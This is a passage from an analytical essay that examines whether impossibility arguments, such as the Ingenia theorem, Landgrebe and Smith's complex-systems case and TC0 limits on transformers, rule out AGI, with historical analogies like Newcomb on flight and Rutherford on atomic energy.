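A critic who uses an impossibility result against an AI approach therefore has to check that the result's assumptions apply to that approach. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of impossibility claims relevant to AI and find that some are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions that limit their use. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the example of the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that machines cannot equal minds. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent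 formal system of sufficient complexity contains a true sentence it can't prove. His argument assumes that a real program is more like a perfect logician, who instantly knows everything that follows from a set of axioms, than like a person, who makes mistakes and contradicts himself. The theorem is correct, but it may not describe the machines that people want to build.

### Perpetual motion

The law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines in a similar way. A typical design is a wheel with weights on hinged arms that swing outward on the side going down, so that the weights there pull harder. But after a full turn every weight is back at its original height, so gravity has supplied as much energy as it has taken away, and friction has used some up. Adding magnets, floats or gears doesn't change this result, so a critic can reject the design without finding the mistake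 in the blueprint.

Unlike Wantzel's theorem, the law depends on experiments, so an experiment could in principle refute it. But so many different experiments support the law that when an invention seems to violate it, a mistake by the inventor is a better explanation than an error in the law.

Even the law of conservation of energy is easy to misapply. In 1903 radium seemed almost like perpetual motion, because it kept giving out heat without any visible fuel. The energy was coming from inside its atoms. The law rules out creating energy, so a machine that draws on an unnoticed store of energy doesn't violate it.

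Physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine without building it because any design would violate conservation of energy. To rule out an AI approach in the same way, a critic would need to show that AGI requires something no version of the approach can provide. Nobody has found such a limitation that is as well established as conservation of energy.

### Newcomb on flying machines

In October 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that flight might be impossible, like trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. The scientific quotation website Todayinsci dates his article in *The Independent* to 22 October, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb concludes that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He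 thought the demonstration was "as complete as it is possible" for a physical demonstration to be.

His main argument was that a flying machine gets worse at carrying its own weight as it gets larger. Doubling every dimension makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. A machine that fits in a watch-case might therefore carry a button, but a large enough copy would not fly at all. A newspaper summary of the original article, *The Prospects for Flying*, also reports this argument.

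The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to copies of a single design. Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that inventors could change the design, and Newcomb agreed. The argument also leaves out speed. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can support itself by flying 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed helped, but he imagined the pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second and couldn't see how anyone would land. "Once he stops he falls a dead mass," he wrote. But Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides and landed nearly all of them before he died in a crash in 1896.

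Newcomb considered steam and electricity as sources of power, and thought flight might need a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, and flew at about 50 feet per second. So Newcomb was wrong even about the materials and machinery of his own time. He had ruled out every way of combining them, though his arguments covered only the few he had considered.

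### Rutherford on atomic energy

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy was more careful than people remember. The leading nuclear physicist of his day, he spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Reports soon dropped the qualification. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in *Nature*, called such expectations "the merest moonshine", and *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. In another version of his remarks, though, Rutherford went further and doubted that atomic energy would ever be commercially useful.

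When Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, he was talking about particle accelerators. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. The physicist Ernest Lawrence called this "purely a matter of marksmanship", but nobody has built a power station by aiming the protons better.

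Rutherford's calculation left out the possibility of a chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases two more neutrons, each of them can split another nucleus. After 80 doublings the reaction has split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium, and the experimenter has supplied only the first neutron. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in London in the autumn of 1933, while thinking about a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. His first candidate material, beryllium, was unsuitable. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium, and the first reactor ran four years later.

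Rutherford's qualified statement was true, unlike Newcomb's, because nobody in 1933 knew how to get useful power from atoms. In January 1936 Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could produce slow ones with little energy. Bohr was more pessimistic that month, and said that the goal seemed more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advanced. A forecaster who ruled out atomic energy because of expert opinion in 1936 would have had to reconsider less than three years later, when fission was discovered.

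Rutherford also may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin thinks he was discouraging people in order to delay a terrible weapon, according to the summary in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). In about 1930, Rutherford had told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether that was foresight or idle chatter.

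### Why famous mistakes give no error rate

Defenders of an unpopular approach often bring up Newcomb and Rutherford, but such stories don't show how often dismissals are wrong, because wrong dismissals usually make better stories than correct ones. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are right about 900 of them. If people remember half of the wrong dismissals and 1% of the correct ones, they will remember 50 mistakes and nine successes. Experts will then seem to be wrong about 85% of the time, although they were wrong only 10% of the time.

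In the same essay, Newcomb also dismissed the idea of making a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow vessel, because atmospheric pressure would crush it. Nobody has flown one since, but hardly anyone quotes this successful prediction. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining proposals for perpetual motion and for trisecting the angle. The Academy was right about both, although it relied largely on a long record of failed attempts, since the conservation of energy and Wantzel's proof about trisection were not established until decades later.

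To estimate how often dismissals are wrong, somebody would have to collect them without regard to how they turned out. The closest study in AI is by Armstrong and colleagues, who analysed 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, and more than a third were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. This is good evidence that experts have been bad at predicting when AGI will arrive, but we can learn little from it about how often they are wrong when they say that a method cannot work.

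The same study examines five predictions in detail. Their fame makes them a misleading sample, but comparing two of them is still useful because it shows that a forecaster who went by credentials in 1965 would have trusted the wrong people. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. The organisers included some of the most qualified people in the world, but they were badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues could find no relevant expertise in Dreyfus's background, yet they judge that he did much better, although he pushed his conclusions too far.

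Judging afterwards whether a prediction came true is also hard. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct. A study of dismissals would have the same difficulty, especially with claims as vague as "this approach is a dead end".

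### The arguments from the brain and from universality

Supporters of an approach sometimes try to bypass these difficulties by arguing that it must be able to succeed. One such argument is that the brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible and any supposed law that forbids it must be wrong. This is a strong reply to the claim that no physical system could be an AGI.

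The example of the brain is a much weaker reply to someone who says that a particular approach will fail. Newcomb wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", and his reasoning was sound, even though people flew soon afterwards. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, but not that an engine, a wooden frame and a passenger could. In the same way, a brain shows that some arrangement of matter can learn about as widely as a person does, but not that a network trained on text can. A supporter of the approach also has to show that it shares whatever makes the brain work, or that a computer could simulate a brain, which some critics dispute. Even a successful simulation would not necessarily show that language models can work.

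The comparison with birds doesn't favour critics either. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, so an approach can differ from nature's method and still work.

The other argument is from universality. According to McCarthy, Minsky showed in 1954 that almost any proposed model of a neuron can be used to build a universal computer, one that can run any program. If some program would be an AGI, then some network of such neurons would be one too. A related result from 1989 is that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as we like. For a function of one number, the idea is simple. A hidden unit's output can rise from 0 to 1 at any chosen point. Subtracting the output of a unit that rises slightly later leaves a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

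These results refute the claim that neural networks in general cannot represent the solution to some problem of this kind. But they don't guarantee that the network will be a practical size. One simple method for answering any yes-or-no question about a picture uses a separate hidden unit for each picture whose answer is yes. With 400 points, as in Rosenblatt's machine, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10¹²⁰, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table listing the right answer for every picture would be universal in the same sense, but nobody thinks writing one out is a promising route to AGI. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function over a limited range, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885.

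Universality also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers of the same design to multiply. Any theorem about what that design can represent applies to both, but only one learned to multiply.

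## Has machine learning been proved unable to reach AGI?

Two groups of researchers argue that machine learning cannot reach AGI for mathematical reasons. One group says that learning to behave like a person from examples would take impossibly long. The other says that human intelligence is too complex for anyone to model adequately with mathematics. Both groups mean their arguments to cover systems that nobody has built yet, so if either is right, more computing power or a better kind of neural network won't bring machine learning to AGI.

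### The Ingenia theorem

The argument about time comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real engineer. Dr. Ingenia can freely use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and can sample human behaviour without limit. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors or bias. The proof also assumes, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist. Dr. Ingenia's task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that does so at least roughly.

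To prove anything about this problem, they have to define it exactly. They write each situation as a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour as another string of fixed length. For each situation, some of the possible behaviours are human-like. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

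P(human-like) ≥ c + ε(n),

where c is the share of possible behaviours that are human-like. The learning method may even fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). The margins ε and δ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose that n is 100, d is 2, and one of two possible behaviours is human-like. A program then passes if it is right 50.01% of the time, and the method passes if it finds such a program once in 10,000 attempts.

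The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can sample examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver must determine whether some efficient program of at most a certain length predicts the digit perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of these is true.

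Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We can feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the digits as behaviours, and test the program it returns on new examples. The method will sometimes return a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but it can't if no program beats chance. So we run the method many times, keep the program with the best score and check whether it really beats a coin toss. If its true accuracy is 51%, for example, 40,000 new examples are enough to tell, because a coin-tosser's score on that many would typically vary by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The number of runs and tests grows only as a power of n, so the procedure is fast if the learning method is. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so AI-by-Learning can't have one either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the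 Ingenia theorem.

They draw two conclusions. The first is that nobody can call AGI inevitable, because that would require a practical procedure that is bound to find it. The second, much stronger conclusion is that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad human ability such as language or perception. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

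Working AI systems seem to conflict with this. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that developers either use fast procedures or cut slow ones short, so their systems cannot have solved the problem. They think current systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously, and that even much better systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the theorem's low standard. Suppose a program has to predict the next word a person writes, from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Random guessing is right once in 50,000 times. "The" makes up about a twentieth of English text, so a program that always guesses "the" is right about once in twenty times, and language models do much better than that. The authors could answer that human behaviour includes far more than the next word, but even the program that always guesses "the" meets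 the theorem's standard for this part of human behaviour, and they say that current systems fail to meet it.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a flaw in the argument. A version of this reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often each pairing of situation and behaviour occurs. In the proof, however, D can be any distribution that an efficient program could generate. The proof requires this generality because it gives the learning method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples.

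The theorem shows that for every fast learning method, there is some data it cannot learn. The paper's conclusion requires that no fast method can learn human behaviour, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. One is labelling the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 contest that a neural network won. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs", the mathematics stays the same, and we seem to have proved that no fast method can learn to label the photographs. The same substitution works for a trivial task, such as telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Machines can learn both tasks, so the proof can't show that a task is intractable unless it uses some fact about that particular task.

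The theorem does establish that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples. Researchers have known this since at least the 1980s. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a message into a short code, are designed so that anyone can compute the code quickly, but examples of messages and their codes don't help to predict the code for a new message.

People can carry out such a procedure with pen and paper, so a defender of the theorem could say that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that whether those parts can be learned depends on what the data include. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as it did for the small network that Bai and colleagues taught to multiply. If a message is encrypted with a random secret key that the data leave out, no machine can learn to predict the result, but no person could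 either, so an AGI wouldn't need to.

The theorem also leaves out training by reward, which developers now use on language models. Dr. Ingenia learns only from samples of behaviour. A system trained by reward can learn to solve a problem by a method that no person has used, and an AGI doesn't have to behave as people do.

### Why learning needs assumptions

Guerzhoy thinks any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preferences. The no-free-lunch theorems show why a learner needs these preferences. Roughly, if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

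A lamp controlled by three switches illustrates this. The switches have eight possible settings, and each setting can leave the lamp on or off, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. After a learner has seen what happens with five settings, eight rules still fit, because each of the three unseen settings could leave the lamp on or off. For each unseen setting, four of the remaining rules turn the lamp on and four leave it off. If all the rules are equally likely, the learner can do no better than chance on the unseen settings, whatever method it uses.

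Now suppose the learner assumes that the lamp depends on only one switch, and that flipping that switch on may turn the lamp either on or off. That leaves six rules, and the learner can identify the right one from three examples: the lamp with all the switches off, with only the first on, and with only the second on. If the first or second switch changes the lamp, that switch is the one that matters. If neither does, it is the third. The learner can then predict the other five settings correctly. If the assumption is wrong, the predictions may be wrong too.

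The convolutional network that won the 2012 contest was built on a useful assumption of this kind. It applied the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so it didn't have to learn what an edge looks like separately for every position. This suits photographs, because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it wouldn't help in learning a hash function.

The Ingenia theorem covers learning methods with any inductive bias. But a bias that fails on artificial data may suit human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, people usually follow the rules of chess when they play it and the rules of grammar when they talk. Guerzhoy does not claim to know of a bias good enough for AGI, and accepts that it may be impossible to find one.

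Proving that *every* method fails on one particular target also faces a basic difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program that behaves like a person exists. A "method" that ignored the data and printed that program would solve the problem. Nobody knows how to write this method, but its existence rules out a theorem that no method works for human behaviour. A critic would have to show that people cannot find any method that works, which depends on what researchers know and try as well as on mathematics.

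### What NP-hardness does and doesn't imply

Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can always solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. NP contains those for which a method can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, that even methods that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.

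NP-hardness applies to methods that must handle every case, including the worst. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes this result and points out that it doesn't make every practical case hard. Researchers now train networks with billions of weights, so NP-hardness alone isn't enough to rule out an approach.

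The best-known NP-hard problem is 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a *China Science Daily* news report (许, 2026), describes it as a puzzle about switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, while a few hundred have more settings than the observable universe has atoms. If each rule names only two switches, however, a fast method always works. Guerzhoy uses this as an analogy for why, before we call a particular puzzle hard because its general type is NP-hard, we need to check that it isn't one of the easy ones.

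NP-hardness also doesn't mean that the time required grows exponentially. To conclude that it does for 3-SAT, researchers relied on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of switches and c is a fixed number above zero. The hypothesis could be false even if P ≠ NP.

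The hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026. An OpenAI model found a faster algorithm, and the company verified the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to 许, Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves joined the team that worked through the result, and Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which a Claude model discovered. The expression 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, a puzzle with 10,000 switches would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The number of steps would still grow faster than any fixed power of n, so the refutation does not settle whether P = NP.

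The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the Ingenia theorem, which never used the hypothesis. It does weaken the paper's interpretation of the theorem, which is that scaling up to situations of human complexity will necessarily take an astronomical amount of resources. NP-hardness alone never showed this, and nobody can now fill the gap by assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. As far as anyone has proved, an NP-hard problem might take about n^(log₂ n) steps. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, which is far too many for a laptop but tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

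The theorem's learning problem could still require exponential time, because the new algorithms are for 3-SAT, and translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many switches that the speedup disappears. But there would now have to be a separate reason to believe that it does. Researchers had also relied on the hypothesis for nearly thirty years, so its failure is some reason to be less sure of other unproved assumptions about hardness, including the one the theorem depends on.

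The refutation doesn't make machine learning any easier in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only on puzzles too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that such a puzzle would need at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or rules, a number with 39,457 digits.

Complexity theory has some practical bearing on the limits of AI, although the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* holds that it has none. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post from before the refutation, observes that AI has provided most of the good consequences of P = NP while cryptographic codes have remained unbreakable. Cryptographers want codes that are hard to break with almost every key, so worst-case hardness isn't enough for them. A critic who wanted to rule out learning from human behaviour would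 likewise need evidence that this particular task is hard.

Evolution shows that creatures capable of human language can be produced with finite resources, but not that engineers have enough resources to do it or that learning from text would require fewer. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), argues that if producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This omits the possibility that the problem is intractable in general but was solvable at the one size evolution faced, given a whole planet and about four billion years. Intractability concerns how fast the required resources grow with the size of the problem, not whether it can be solved at a particular size.

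### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and their argument doesn't depend on how long learning takes. They first made it in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defend it against critics in a 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They reason that a computer can only run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. On their account, if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no computer, however powerful, can reproduce that system's behaviour.

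They think this applies to human intelligence because it comes from a complex system, namely a living body in a natural and social environment. They define a complex system as one that evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They argue that mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that a conversation or a response to a new situation depends on the whole system.

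The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier across many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

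so their average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who wins half the time therefore has a multiplier of √0.9, or about 0.949, and loses about 5% a round.

Both figures are correct. After two rounds, a player who began with $100 is equally likely to have had two wins, a win then a loss, a loss then a win, or two losses. These leave $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, and only about one player in seven has made money.

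Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Developers train a system to make few errors on a sample of data, but its error rate on that sample is a good guide to its future errors only if the new data come from the same distribution. If human life is non-ergodic, they argue, the future will keep differing from the training data, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee a low error rate in use.

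But the gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. A program that knows the two multipliers and their probabilities can calculate everything in the last two paragraphs. A program that doesn't know them can learn them by watching the game, since they stay the same from round to round. It can also work out how to profit. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss, so a win and a loss together produce a gain of 1.25%.

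A learner can also adapt to a non-ergodic process while it is happening. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and keeps tossing it. The average over all such sequences is 50% heads, but each sequence settles near either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. After a few tosses, though, a learner can tell which coin it is and predict about 90% of the remaining tosses correctly.

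Landgrebe and Smith agree that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems and warn against generalising from it. So they need a stronger premise than non-ergodicity, something like that human situations have too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from. People do learn from experience, though, so some patterns must recur. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But they don't show that the brain does this with something no computer could have.

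It is also a mistake to infer "impossible" from "no guarantee", much like reading the Ingenia theorem as a prediction of failure. People have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either. A trained system may do badly when conditions change, which is a good reason to test it under new conditions or let it continue learning, but this does not prove that every such system will fail.

### Does AGI need an exact model of the brain?

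The computer scientist William Rapaport, who taught at the same university as Smith, objects mainly to the step from modelling the brain to building AGI. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the book as saying that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". In Rapaport's terms, an emulation does a task in the same way as the original, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. AGI doesn't even need to reproduce any particular person's results, since people differ. It only has to perform within the human range. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain.

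Rapaport compared the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. The comparison is fair to the book's premise, but supporters of machine learning still have to show that large neural networks can reach AGI. Rapaport doubted this, and he expected AGI to need some symbolic methods too. He wrote that Landgrebe and Smith had at best shown that statistical learning with neural networks would not be enough by itself.

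Another weak point is the precision that Landgrebe and Smith require. They want self-driving cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof," which human drivers don't have. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than people do. Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and that a creature that tried to take in everything would be unable to act. People have also built steam engines without being able to model their turbulence exactly.

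Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models are possible, citing language models, which produce mostly correct syntax. But they hold that intelligence requires all of a system's processes to work, because drugs and brain diseases that disrupt only some of them can badly impair intelligence. This shows that a human brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car doesn't need a fuel pump.

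Landgrebe and Smith could give up the claim about emulation and still argue that intelligent behaviour cannot be adequately modelled. Rapaport replies that "cannot" could mean either that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. The conclusion depends on the second claim, but most of the book's evidence supports only the first, and the book often refers to "existing" or "known" mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof that no future mathematics will help, and instead cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

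The 2026 paper doesn't fill this gap. Its authors write that they "do not think" the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole. This may be right, but it is a judgement about what people will discover, like Newcomb's judgement about flying machines. Rapaport also notes that they come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict. If that is part of the definition, they can't show that the brain is a complex system without separate evidence that nobody can model it that well. Pointing out that the brain is complicated isn't enough.

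Landgrebe and Smith do have good answers to some supporters of AI. They point out the limits of universal approximation, and they also address the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply that the principle is unproved, and that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but most AI researchers aren't trying to do that.

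Their last reply is weaker. They say even an exact simulation of a brain would only reproduce one course of events in a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a person's life is also one course of events, and people don't have to predict their whole environment to be intelligent. An exact simulation that could respond to its surroundings as the person would have would be an AGI by any reasonable definition.

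In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fails because they name no law that AGI would break. Since they are materialists, that law would have to allow general intelligence in brains but forbid it in computers. Their claim that nobody can obtain the mathematical model needed to build AGI is not such a law. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them, and the developers of a neural network don't write down the rules it learns.

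Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the benchmarks that developers use as evidence of progress, though they acknowledge that a bad test doesn't prove that the ability is absent. More usefully, they predict that continued testing on material outside the training data will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text they have never seen. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which depended on long arguments that no training data could have contained. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that mathematics is a logic system with exact rules, and that they were more concerned with conversation and everyday life. That reply would be consistent with their theory, but it would make their prediction much narrower than the one they published.

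## Do the known limits of transformers rule out language models?

Theorems about transformers are firmer than the general arguments against machine learning, because a transformer has an exact definition and "human behaviour" doesn't. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer which answers straight after reading its input can solve only a limited class of problems, whatever its size and training. They thought this might be an inherent weakness of scaling. But the proof doesn't cover most current language models, because they don't answer straight away.

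### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets a token's list draw on earlier tokens' lists from the previous layer. All the revisions in a layer happen at once, which suits parallel hardware, so a model with 100 layers makes only 100 revisions in a row before it outputs a token. A longer input adds lists to revise without increasing the number of revisions made in a row.

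Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and somebody calls out a series of swaps, such as "first and fourth" and then "second and fourth". Finding the final order by carrying out the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A team of helpers can do it faster. One helper works out the joint effect of the first two swaps, another does the next two, and so on. The team then combines those results in pairs, and repeats this until one result is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though, and nobody knows a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds and a reasonable number of helpers.

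### What a single pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can do anything that a transformer can do in one pass. These circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates and majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input length n. But the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for every n.

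*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual kind of proof. Each layer of a transformer multiplies, adds and averages numbers, and a shallow circuit can do each of these operations. Joining the circuits for all the layers gives a deeper circuit, but its depth is still fixed because the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The theorem assumes that the number of bits in each of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to give every token its own number. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so on very long inputs the theorem allows more precision than they have. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute any computable function had assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far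 beyond anything practical, so adding more bits to real models would not avoid it.

TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and division, so the theorem can't explain why the small network that Bai and colleagues trained failed to learn multiplication.

Several other problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is the cup problem with five cups (a TC⁰ circuit can solve it for four or fewer). Others are checking whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another, whether a system of linear equations has a solution, and whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal also list general planning and the satisfiability problem, of which 3-SAT is a special case, but these two are probably hard for every computer, so they don't count against transformers in particular.

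"Probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰. For the cup problem, the proof would have to show that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to log n. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still has to assume this. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is even open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of quickly solvable problems, though most complexity theorists would be astonished if it did.

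Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their negative results are about exact solutions and apply only when the input is long enough. For the cup problem, the input may have to be very long. Combining swaps in pairs takes 16 rounds for 64,000 swaps, so if a few layers can do one round, a model with 100 layers has enough depth. The theorem also does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

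### Hahn on parity

An earlier result had seemed more damaging, because it concerned a much easier problem. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) showed that transformers with "hard" attention cannot compute parity, a problem that perceptrons had also failed to solve. With hard attention, each attention head uses only the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that for any such transformer, a small share of the input symbols can be fixed so that they attract nearly all the attention, leaving the output dependent on only a few of the remaining symbols. But changing any one symbol changes the parity, so the transformer must get some inputs wrong.

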